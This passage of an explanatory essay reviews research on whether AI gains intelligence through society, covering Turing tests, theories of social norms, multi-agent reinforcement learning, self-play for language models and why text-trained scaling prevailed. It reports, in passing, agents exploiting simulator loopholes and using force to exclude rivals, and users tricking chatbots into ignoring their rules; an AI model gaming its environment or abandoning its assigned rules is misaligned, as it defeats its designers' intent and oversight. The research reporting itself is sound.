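Machines have done worse in other tests. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) compared two versions of the test. In the simple version, judges chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the stricter one, they spoke to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge correctly told them apart, so they had a reason to cooperate. An off-the-shelf language model passed the simple version but failed the stricter one. Rahimov and colleagues also describe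 an experiment with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. That model is now several generations old, and the much better results in Finland suggest that much of the gap has closed.

Machines still find it harder to pass as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best spoken-dialogue system to be human in 38% of English conversations, compared with 87% for real speakers. But listeners can recognize a machine by the sound of its voice, so this is weak evidence about whether it lacks a social life.

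### Does reading count as being embedded?

Taken literally, the prediction has failed for conversations of up to 15 minutes. The Finnish games lasted longer, but judges typically asked only about five questions, so the results don't show what would happen in an hour of rapid conversation. Nobody has published the best test of Edmonds's claim, which would have the same people talk to the same machine repeatedly over weeks. The comparison with a patient who cannot form memories is wrong within a single conversation, because a language model takes in everything said so far before it replies. The comparison still applies between conversations for models that keep no record, though developers can give them one.

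A defender of the theory could also argue that language models are embedded in society through text. Collins has compared a fluent speaker to a thermometer in a liquid. The thermometer shows the liquid's temperature, and the speaker's language likewise belongs to the society they live in. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing is at least partly immersed in that society. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, accept much of this. They write that neural networks come much closer to being embedded in human societies than earlier AI did, and they count the success of language models as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge.

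This reply, like the similar one about AI's mathematical results, preserves the theory but leaves little reason to give a machine its own society. It also makes the claim hard to test unless its defenders can name something that reading doesn't provide.

Collins and Thorne say that a model trained on published text misses the conversations between experts. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. It came from a physics professor and looked professional, but they recognised it as fringe work and ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed wrong. Scientists acquire this kind of judgment largely by talking to one another in closed groups, before anyone writes the knowledge down. A model that learns from the published record should therefore be least reliable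 in the newest areas of a science.

The argument is plausible for fields that depend on knowing whom to trust, but weaker where a machine can check the answer, as in the mathematical results of 2026. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers that gives a similar hint. The model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. However, Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify a machine, perhaps because people have written so much about them.

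### Learning what is appropriate

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account of what an agent gets from society. It starts from the observation that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and usually know without thinking what is appropriate in each setting. These standards are often arbitrary and change over time.

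In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. It becomes a norm when people across a community routinely approve of those who follow it or disapprove of those who don't. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Nobody can state the implicit ones exactly. Friends and relatives also develop standards from their shared history, such as taking turns paying for dinner.

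Leibo and colleagues think individuals apply these standards by completing patterns. A person takes in the situation, recalls similar ones, and produces what would normally come next, much as a language model continues a text. They describe humans as if each had a language model in the brain, and defend this as a useful model rather than a literal truth.

If Leibo and colleagues are right, language models learned social behaviour by a process similar to ours and already have a good deal of common sense. AI safety researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A robot run by a language model needs only an instruction to act as a human cleaner would. Its typical failure is to stop following its assigned role, as happens when a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Leibo and colleagues contrast this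 with agents built purely by reinforcement learning, which seemed likely to develop goals very foreign to us.

The theory also implies that no amount of general text can teach a model to fit in everywhere. Behavior that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be wrong for customer service, and a single standard for all communities may satisfy none of them. Norms shift and depend on continuing approval and disapproval, so a model with a fixed picture of them will gradually go out of date unless people keep correcting it. Implicit norms should be the hardest to learn from text, for much the same reason Collins gives about experts. Fitting in also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since whole societies have regarded slavery as appropriate.

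The same reasoning applies to agents that grow up in a simulated society. They would learn the standards of that society, which might be as arbitrary as a preference for the letter M. They might get along well with one another but find human expectations as foreign as we find their codes.

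## Populations of agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers came closest to raising agents in a society of their own between about 2017 and 2023, when they used reinforcement learning to train groups of neural networks in shared video-game worlds. These agents could learn far more than the Lausanne robots, whose few connections did not change during their lifetimes, and some beat strong human players. The approach has since lost its central place in AI, but it remains the most direct test of the claim that agents can make one another more intelligent.

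### How other learners change the training

An agent that learns alone usually faces a world with fixed rules, so an action that worked yesterday should work today. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the world the others are learning about. In hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker may learn to look behind a certain door and then find that nobody hides there any more. Learning algorithms often become unstable in such cases because they depend on past experience remaining a good guide.

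The advantage, as with AlphaGo Zero, is that the difficulty adjusts itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo formula, which is widely used to rate chess players. If two players have ratings *f* and *g*, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*f* − *g*)))

where α is a constant that sets the scale. Take α to be 1 and suppose a learner improves its rating by 0.1. Against an equal opponent, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%. Against an opponent rated 5 points lower, it rises from 99.33% to 99.39%, which is too small a change to learn much from. The same is true against a much stronger opponent. In self-play the opponent is always about equal, so even small improvements affect the results.

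### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's best-known experiment of this kind was a game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Neither team got any reward for using the boxes or ramps.

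| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the fort | About 380 million |
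| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible because an agent could push itself along while standing on a box, and a box it was holding moved with it. Agents also found other loopholes, such as running out of the play area behind a box. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in, instead of building the large fort around the food that the researchers had expected.

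This is a clear example of an autocurriculum, but the results also support Clune's argument that a fixed world limits what rivals can learn from each other. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages appeared. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* acknowledges that even the full version would probably never get beyond six stages. The agents were also trained with the help of a second network, which could see the whole world and estimated how well the game was going. When the researchers restricted its view, the agents never got past the third stage with the same computing power.

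To test whether the agents had learned anything more general, the researchers retrained them on five new tasks in the same world. On three of these, they learned slightly faster and ended up with slightly higher scores than agents that had started from scratch or had first trained through curiosity-driven exploration. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. OpenAI concluded that the agents knew how to move objects precisely to build a shelter but could not use that skill elsewhere without much more training.

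### Capture the Flag and StarCraft

Google's AI company DeepMind trained larger populations on commercial games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes thirty agents that learned to play a version of Capture the Flag, in which teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents learned from the screen images and the points they scored, on maps that changed with every game. A matchmaking system gave each agent teammates and opponents of similar skill. A slower, evolutionary process replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones and adjusted how much each agent valued events such as picking up a flag.

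A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people with experience of such games, on maps that were new to both sides. Two professional games testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for 12 hours and still won just 25% of their games. The agents had an advantage partly because they reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit their targets more often. They kept winning after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Agents could also play with human partners they had never met, at least in a game where teammates share a goal.

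StarCraft II is a harder game, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained their agent, AlphaStar, to imitate recorded human games. They then trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat every player in the league. Another three looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The league also kept copies of its members from earlier in training, and grew to almost 900 players. The final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

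The league helped refine the agents' skills, but many of those skills came from human players. Before joining the league, an agent that had only imitated people was already better than 84% of human players. In smaller test runs, rated on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0, main agents reached 1,540 without the nine specialists and 1,824 with them. Without any human data, the main agents reached only 149, well below the easiest opponent that comes with the game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) states that even a diverse league would have had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

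### Why self-play stalls

AlphaStar needed a league because an agent that plays only its latest version can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that each version beats the one before but the agent never improves overall. In the StarCraft tests, plain self-play produced a high rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the earlier version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that also trained against older versions.

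Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game in which two players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, every player's wins and losses cancel out, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose, for example, that A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. These results are what one would get if A had a rating of 1, B and C had ratings of 0, and a cycle added 2 points to each win:

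| Result | Margin | Due to ratings | Due to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B beats C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C beats A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A has the highest rating, but a learner that plays like A will discover that C beats it and switch to C. It will then switch to B, which beats C, and then back to A, which beats B. Self-play works well when ratings mostly determine who wins, because beating the latest version then usually means beating all the earlier ones. When the cycle matters more, the learner can keep improving against its latest opponent without making overall progress.

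The usual solution is to keep a varied population and train new agents against a mixture of its members. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on games in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and it greatly outperformed self-play. A population can stop agents from forgetting what they have learned, but it cannot add anything to the game, so its members stop learning from one another once they have found the strategies worth playing.

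### When selfish learners share a resource

In most of real social life, one side can gain without the other losing. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a social dilemma in which 12 agents gathered apples. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and a patch that the agents had stripped bare did not recover until the next game. Each agent learned independently and was rewarded only for its own apples. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

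An agent playing alone learned to harvest apples sustainably. When agents played in a group, they moved more or less at random at first and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they had become so good at gathering that they stripped the patches before the apples could regrow. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games and eventually rose slightly above its original level. This was because the agents had learned to remove their rivals with the beam, which left fewer agents gathering at any one time, and not because they had learned restraint. Without the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. When only one of the 12 agents could fire it, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. Inequality was greater on maps where agents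 could more easily keep one another out.

So trial and error can preserve a shared resource, but here it did so through force and exclusion. According to *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning in such groups cannot avoid exhausting the resource without an extra mechanism, such as punishment or reputation. This suggests that living together is not enough to make selfish learners considerate.

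### Cooperation with strangers

Designers can instead make agents care about the group by giving every member a share of the total reward. This leaves open how such agents would treat outsiders, which the experiments with cloned robots did not test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of tests for this purpose, with 21 games and about 85 test situations in which agents met players they had never trained with. In some situations these strangers were a minority, and in others they were the majority and the agents being tested had to fit in with them.

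Leibo and colleagues used three standard algorithms to train both selfish agents and "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards. In two coordination games, the prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones during training but much worse with strangers, in some cases not much better than chance. They had trained only with other cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves against players who took advantage of them.

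Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones, but in Clean Up only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. Players in that game earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. Strangers usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, except in games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn. Sharing rewards therefore made agents better partners for strangers, but also easier to exploit.

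Cooperation could fail even within a population. No algorithm learned the cooking games, in which players had to prepare dishes together. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one of the algorithms did well with their usual partners but badly in a group made up of copies of a single agent, because each had learned a specialised role and relied on the others to do the rest. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that agents fitted too closely to familiar partners can be "extremely brittle". This is a safety concern because a population may look cooperative throughout training and behave differently once it meets people or other companies' agents.

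### Learning from an expert

The theory of autocurricula also requires a way to pass on discoveries, which none of these experiments provided. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents at Google DeepMind to learn from an expert during a game. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed each game. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The expert was a program that had access to the order, and it left partway through some games.

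To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, the researchers compared its scores with the expert present throughout (*A*full), for the first half only (*A*half) and not at all (*A*solo). If *E* is the expert's own score, the measure is

½ × (*A*full − *A*solo)/*E* + ½ × (*A*half − *A*solo)/*E*

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that only follows the expert might score 20 when the expert stays, 10 when the expert leaves halfway and 0 when alone, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that remembers the route after the expert leaves would score 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that scores the same with or without the expert gets 0.

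In a simple world with four spheres, the agent went through all of these stages. It first learned to follow the expert, and then to remember the route. Finally, it learned to work out the order for itself by experimenting, and the measure fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. It became slightly better than the expert, which always went to the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert learned only to avoid the spheres, because visiting them in the wrong order lost points.

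This is good evidence that imitation can give an agent abilities it would not find alone. However, the agent needed a memory, and the researchers also had to train it to predict where the expert was. Without that training, it ignored the expert and learned nothing. Knowledge also passed only from a scripted teacher to a learner. For a culture to build up, learners would have to teach other learners, and each generation would have to add something. The researchers presented their method as a step towards this.

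### Self-play for language models

Language models already have the store of past discoveries that game-playing agents lacked, because they are trained on so much human writing. Researchers were already using self-play to train them further in 2024, and many more such methods appeared in 2025. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and training reinforced whatever had led to a win. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly in mathematics, although the training had included no problems of that kind.

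| Model | Average score before (%) | After imitating expert games (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained to reason | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model, and it helped more than copying 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Models also learned more from an opponent that kept learning than from a fixed one. A model trained against one version of Google's Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, probably because it had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses. In self-play, the win rate stayed between 50% and 53%, as expected when the opponent improves at the same pace.

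The model improved on tasks outside the games, and by much more than the hide-and-seek agents did. Liu and colleagues think habits such as working through a problem case by case carried over from the games. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of the games they examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions. But both rates could have risen because the training encouraged careful reasoning in general, regardless of the game.

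It is also unclear how much of this ability was new. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) distinguishes improving a model's reasoning from "merely activating latent abilities" that it has already learned from text. The table suggests that activation explains a good deal of the improvement. Models that had already received further training gained only 1.4 to 2 points, compared with 8 to 10.5 for the base models. The game results also suggest this. Across six games against another version of Gemini, the base model won 18.7% of the time on average, and self-play raised this to 59.5%. A model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6% of the time without having trained on the games.

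Other researchers have one model set problems and another solve them or, often, use the same model for both roles. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) explains that people can write only so many problems, and that the difficulty of those problems limits what a model can learn, which is the "problem problem" again. *Search Self-play* (2025) says that earlier methods of this type are limited by what the model already knows, so it has its problem-setter look things up. *SPELL* (2025) reports that when several specialised models train together, their gains often level off. *SPICE* (2025) bases its self-play on a collection of documents, and *WIST* (2026) draws on the web, so both return to material from human society.

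The experiments support an important part of the social theory, that learners can keep setting one another useful problems for much longer than a fixed opponent could, and they show that the benefits sometimes extend beyond the game. They do not show compounding innovation, because progress slowed or stopped once the agents had exhausted the game or what the models already knew. Two copies of a model playing noughts and crosses also barely resemble a society. The largest gains outside the games came from models that had first been trained on a vast amount of human writing, whereas the hide-and-seek agents started with no prior training and could transfer very little of what they learned to other tasks.

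## The historical record: why scale won

Self-play now mostly improves models that have already learned from text, which is nearly the reverse of what the founders of artificial life expected. People have variously suggested that simulated societies cost too much to run, that human writing makes them unnecessary, or that funders backed whatever they could measure. Cheaper computing could revive the social route if cost was the main obstacle, and more money could if funding was. Neither would help much if text already contains most of what a simulated society would have to produce.

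### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution is the only known process that has produced human intelligence from scratch, so one way to judge the route is to ask how much computing it would take to repeat. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when AI might transform the economy, and her estimates included one for evolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the reasoning, which counts operations, meaning single additions or multiplications:

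1. Most of our ancestors were tiny, so the average one probably did about as much computing as a nematode, a very small worm.
2. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and together they performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10,000 each.
3. Animals with neurons have been evolving for about a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. The total is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

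By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ operations to train, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). AI companies do not publish such details. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) explains that the figure is based on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI.

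| | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Training GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10²⁷ |
| Nervous systems over a billion years of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in 20 years, because 5²⁰ is about 10¹⁴. But the rate is very unlikely to last that long. Internazionale reports that the energy needed for the largest training runs is doubling every year, and 20 more doublings would multiply it by a million.

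Repeating evolution could take even more computation. Cotra counted only what went on inside nervous systems, and Sempere objects that a simulation would also have to compute the animals' environment. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* likewise argues that the estimate may be far too low. Evolution may also have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent beings have anyone to make such an estimate, so it might fail on most planets like ours even with 10⁴¹ operations.

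On the other hand, engineers don't need to repeat evolution to get what it produced. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the computation in Cotra's estimate took place in worms. Engineers also have a far more efficient way to search. An evolutionary algorithm typically changes a neural network at random and measures only whether the whole network does better or worse. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates for each connection whether strengthening or weakening it would reduce the error. In a network with a billion connections, one example gives a billion of these results, using about three times the computation needed to run the network once.

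Cotra gave more weight to estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does somewhat more computing than a human brain. The middle estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending mostly on how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged. The lowest is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. AI already does much of the coding and research assistance that Cotra expected to come early, but her estimates were for AI that transforms the whole economy, so it is too soon to say whether they were too high.

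A faithful replay of evolution would clearly be too expensive to run. Expense is a weaker explanation of why the actual projects failed, since none of them attempted such a replay. If computing had been the only obstacle, their simulated worlds should have kept slowly producing new forms until the money ran out, but most levelled off before then. More computing might still have helped, because larger worlds may behave differently, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough.

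### What human text already contains

A child can learn in a few weeks to write any number using just ten digits, a system that took civilisations thousands of years to develop. Learning from text offers a similar shortcut, because text contains the results of social evolution, including languages, laws, proofs and arguments about how to behave. A model can learn from these results without repeating the history that produced them.

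Text also records social interactions as they unfold. If a character in a novel has just discovered that her brother lied to her, a model predicting what she will say next has to keep track of what she knew before, what she knows now and how people react to betrayal. A simulated society would provide such examples only after lying and sibling relationships had evolved in it.

A rough calculation shows how much computation this can save. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, 17 powers of ten below her figure for evolution. The comparison favors learning, because a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, but it still suggests that acquiring a culture takes vastly less computation than evolving creatures that can create one. GPT-6 Astra's training used about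 1,000 times the human figure, which is much closer to that figure than to the one for evolution.

It was not obvious at first that the shortcut would work. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, identifies two advances that made it practical. In 2013 researchers at Google showed that a neural network could learn meaningful patterns by predicting the next word across Google Books, so nobody had to label the data by hand. In 2017 another group at Google introduced the Transformer, a design that lets a network relate any word in a passage to any other. Even so, the early results were poor. In an example from Internazionale's article, GPT-1 continued the opening "Albert Einstein is known for" with a story in which Albert takes a phone call from a woman named Veronica and then steps into the shower in his pyjamas. In the same year, DeepMind's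 agents were beating people at Capture the Flag.

By July 2020 the advantages were clearer. Cotra described how a company might automate its customer service calls by training a model first on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. This is close to the method that later produced ChatGPT. A model trained this way gets a great deal of social knowledge from human transcripts and ratings, without a society of agents.

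This explanation fits the evidence from games, where AlphaStar did very badly without human examples. It also implies that the advantage could shrink as the text runs out. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that developers will run short of suitable training data from 2027, and that by 2031 the largest models will have about a fifteenth of the fresh data they could use. These numbers are speculative, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already makes up some of the shortfall. But if text does run short, the old argument that societies can produce new data will become more relevant.

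### Benchmarks and the flow of money

Koch and Peterson offer a different explanation, based on how scientists and funders decide what counts as progress. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers in universities and companies, and officials who had introduced new forms of evaluation. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI research venues.

In their account, AI before the late 1980s had many rival theories and no agreed way to choose among them. The main American funder, the military research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few eminent researchers and hardly checked the results. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant-holders reacted. Researchers impressed one another by solving "toy problems", such as stacking virtual blocks, but this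 rarely led to methods that worked on harder problems. The simulated worlds that won applause at Los Alamos had much in common with these toy problems.

After funding collapsed in the 1980s, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in speech recognition. Each team would build a program to transcribe new recordings, and the most accurate would win the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", but unlike the hand-written rules, it improved with more data and computing power.

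Such a test became known as a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and test material, a measure of success and a public ranking. In the most famous one, ImageNet, programs had to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was almost the same as a 1989 network's, but it ran on graphics cards, which do many calculations at once. This let its makers use 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older network.

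Koch and Peterson found that publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while work on the other machine-learning methods they tracked stayed flat. They attribute this partly to incentives. If researchers need a record score to publish, they are safest making a small improvement to the current best method. Funding had a similar effect. In 2022 the US government spent about $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

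Artificial life had nothing comparable to offer funders. Nobody could say whether Tierra was better than Sugarscape, or by how much. A dataset alone would not have solved the problem, because Langton wanted the standard of fitness to emerge inside the simulated world, and a benchmark imposes one from outside. A field that took his advice would find it hard to measure progress. Axelrod's tournaments show that a score could attract people even to the study of cooperation. They had a common task, a measure of success and a ranking, and entries rose from 14 to 62. But they also turned a question about how societies develop into a contest to write the best program for one game.

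The evidence for this explanation is good for mainstream machine learning, but it extends to artificial life only by analogy, because Koch and Peterson tracked five families of machine-learning methods and artificial life was not one of them. Benchmarks could also help an unpopular method, not only protect popular ones. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a widely understood benchmark changed minds. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over rankings, points out that small gains in a score often depend on the choice of test set or on chance, but AlexNet's lead was far too large to be explained that way.

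Social methods gained an easily understood score when researchers began training populations of agents on commercial games: whether the agents could beat professional players. Some of the richest companies in AI paid for this work. The earlier lack of such a score therefore helps explain why artificial life attracted so little money in the 1990s and 2000s, but not why those companies later changed direction.

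### What the "bitter lesson" counts against

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective by a large margin across 70 years of AI research. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay about the same, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a typical project, methods that can use the extra power catch up and pull ahead.

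Sutton gives the example of chess. The methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. But the winning program, Deep Blue, also drew on human play. According to a note in Cotra's report, its evaluation of positions was tuned by analysing thousands of games between masters. It combined brute computation with a record of what people had learned, as language models do on a much larger scale.

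The lesson counts against societies with hand-written rules, since a faster computer would not make a Sugarscape agent any cleverer. It doesn't count against evolution or self-play in the same way, because both are general methods that can use as much computing as is available. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he said self-play was important to the success of computer Go.

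However, people designed the worlds in which these agents evolved and learned, and extra computing helps little once the agents have exhausted such a world's possibilities. So the lesson also applies to hand-built worlds, as Clune had in effect argued.

It is less clear that language models are an example of the lesson, since they depend on human knowledge for their data. Sutton questioned this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicting that systems able to learn from their own experience would eventually overtake models that learn from what people wrote. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning in training, which is a step in that direction, but they still start with text. The bitter lesson is in any case a generalisation about past winners. It gives a reason to expect some general method to beat hand-written agents, but no reason to expect that method to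 be text prediction rather than evolution.

### Different aims, and OpenAI's change of course

Many artificial-life researchers were not trying to build a useful AI. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2005) presented evolved robots as a tool for studying very simple models of cognition with as few built-in prejudices as possible. A controller with a handful of neurons can suit this purpose better than one with billions, because a scientist has some hope of understanding it. Winfield (2024) similarly treats robots as scientific instruments, and discusses experiments on the evolution of altruism and of backbones in fish. By that standard the Lausanne test of Hamilton's rule was a success, and cleverer robots would only have made it harder to interpret.

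This explains why much of the field never tried to scale up, but not what happened at companies that wanted general intelligence and had the money to pursue it. OpenAI is the most useful case because it worked on both routes at the same time.

In April 2019, OpenAI's team of five agents, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. The agents had learned through ten months of self-play. OpenAI put the total computing at about 770 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total was 770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had announced that February, took about 5 × 10²¹, so the multi-agent project had used roughly 13 times as much computing. OpenAI published its hide-and-seek results in September.

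In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size. A model's prediction error, measured by a quantity called loss, fell along a smooth curve as computing increased. When data and model size were not holding the model back, the loss was roughly proportional to

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. This looks modest, but it held over many powers of ten, so the company could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ operations. The language model had now had nearly five times as much computing as the Dota agents, and OpenAI put it on sale within weeks.

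Several of the rival explanations don't fit OpenAI, which wanted general AI, could afford large experiments of both kinds, and had a clear measure of success in winning at Dota. The two kinds of experiment differed in what the company got for its money. OpenAI Five could play only Dota, and with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. Populations of agents also had no counterpart to the smooth curve. When Lu and colleagues later added agents to their simulated world, the patterns grew larger, but the agents did not become clearly more capable.

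OpenAI's experience is limited evidence because it comes from a single company whose aims were also changing. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, and a program that writes text is much easier to sell than one that plays hide-and-seek. Commercial pressure may well have hastened the move. But the difference in breadth was real, and the best explanation is the data, since text touches on almost everything people do and Dota contains only what its designers put there.

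François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher then at Google, told Koch and Peterson that scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years and that researchers would eventually have to explore new directions. Progress since then has made his first claim outdated. His prediction has partly come true, as some of the ideas researchers have turned to are old ones from artificial life.

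### What survived

The winning method came, in one sense, from the same tradition as the losing ones. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) calls this tradition cybernetic, after the study of self-regulation in animals and machines. He contrasts it with approaches inspired by computers. Koch and Peterson's history supports his view. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks in the 1950s by analogy with brain cells, and the leaders of symbolic AI dismissed them for years.

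However, this shared ancestry gives little support to the social theory. Today's networks inherited the idea that many simple units can learn by adjusting their connections, but not the idea that a mind needs a body to keep alive or companions to deal with.

Some techniques from the multi-agent years survived more directly. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained both OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents, later trained ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred.

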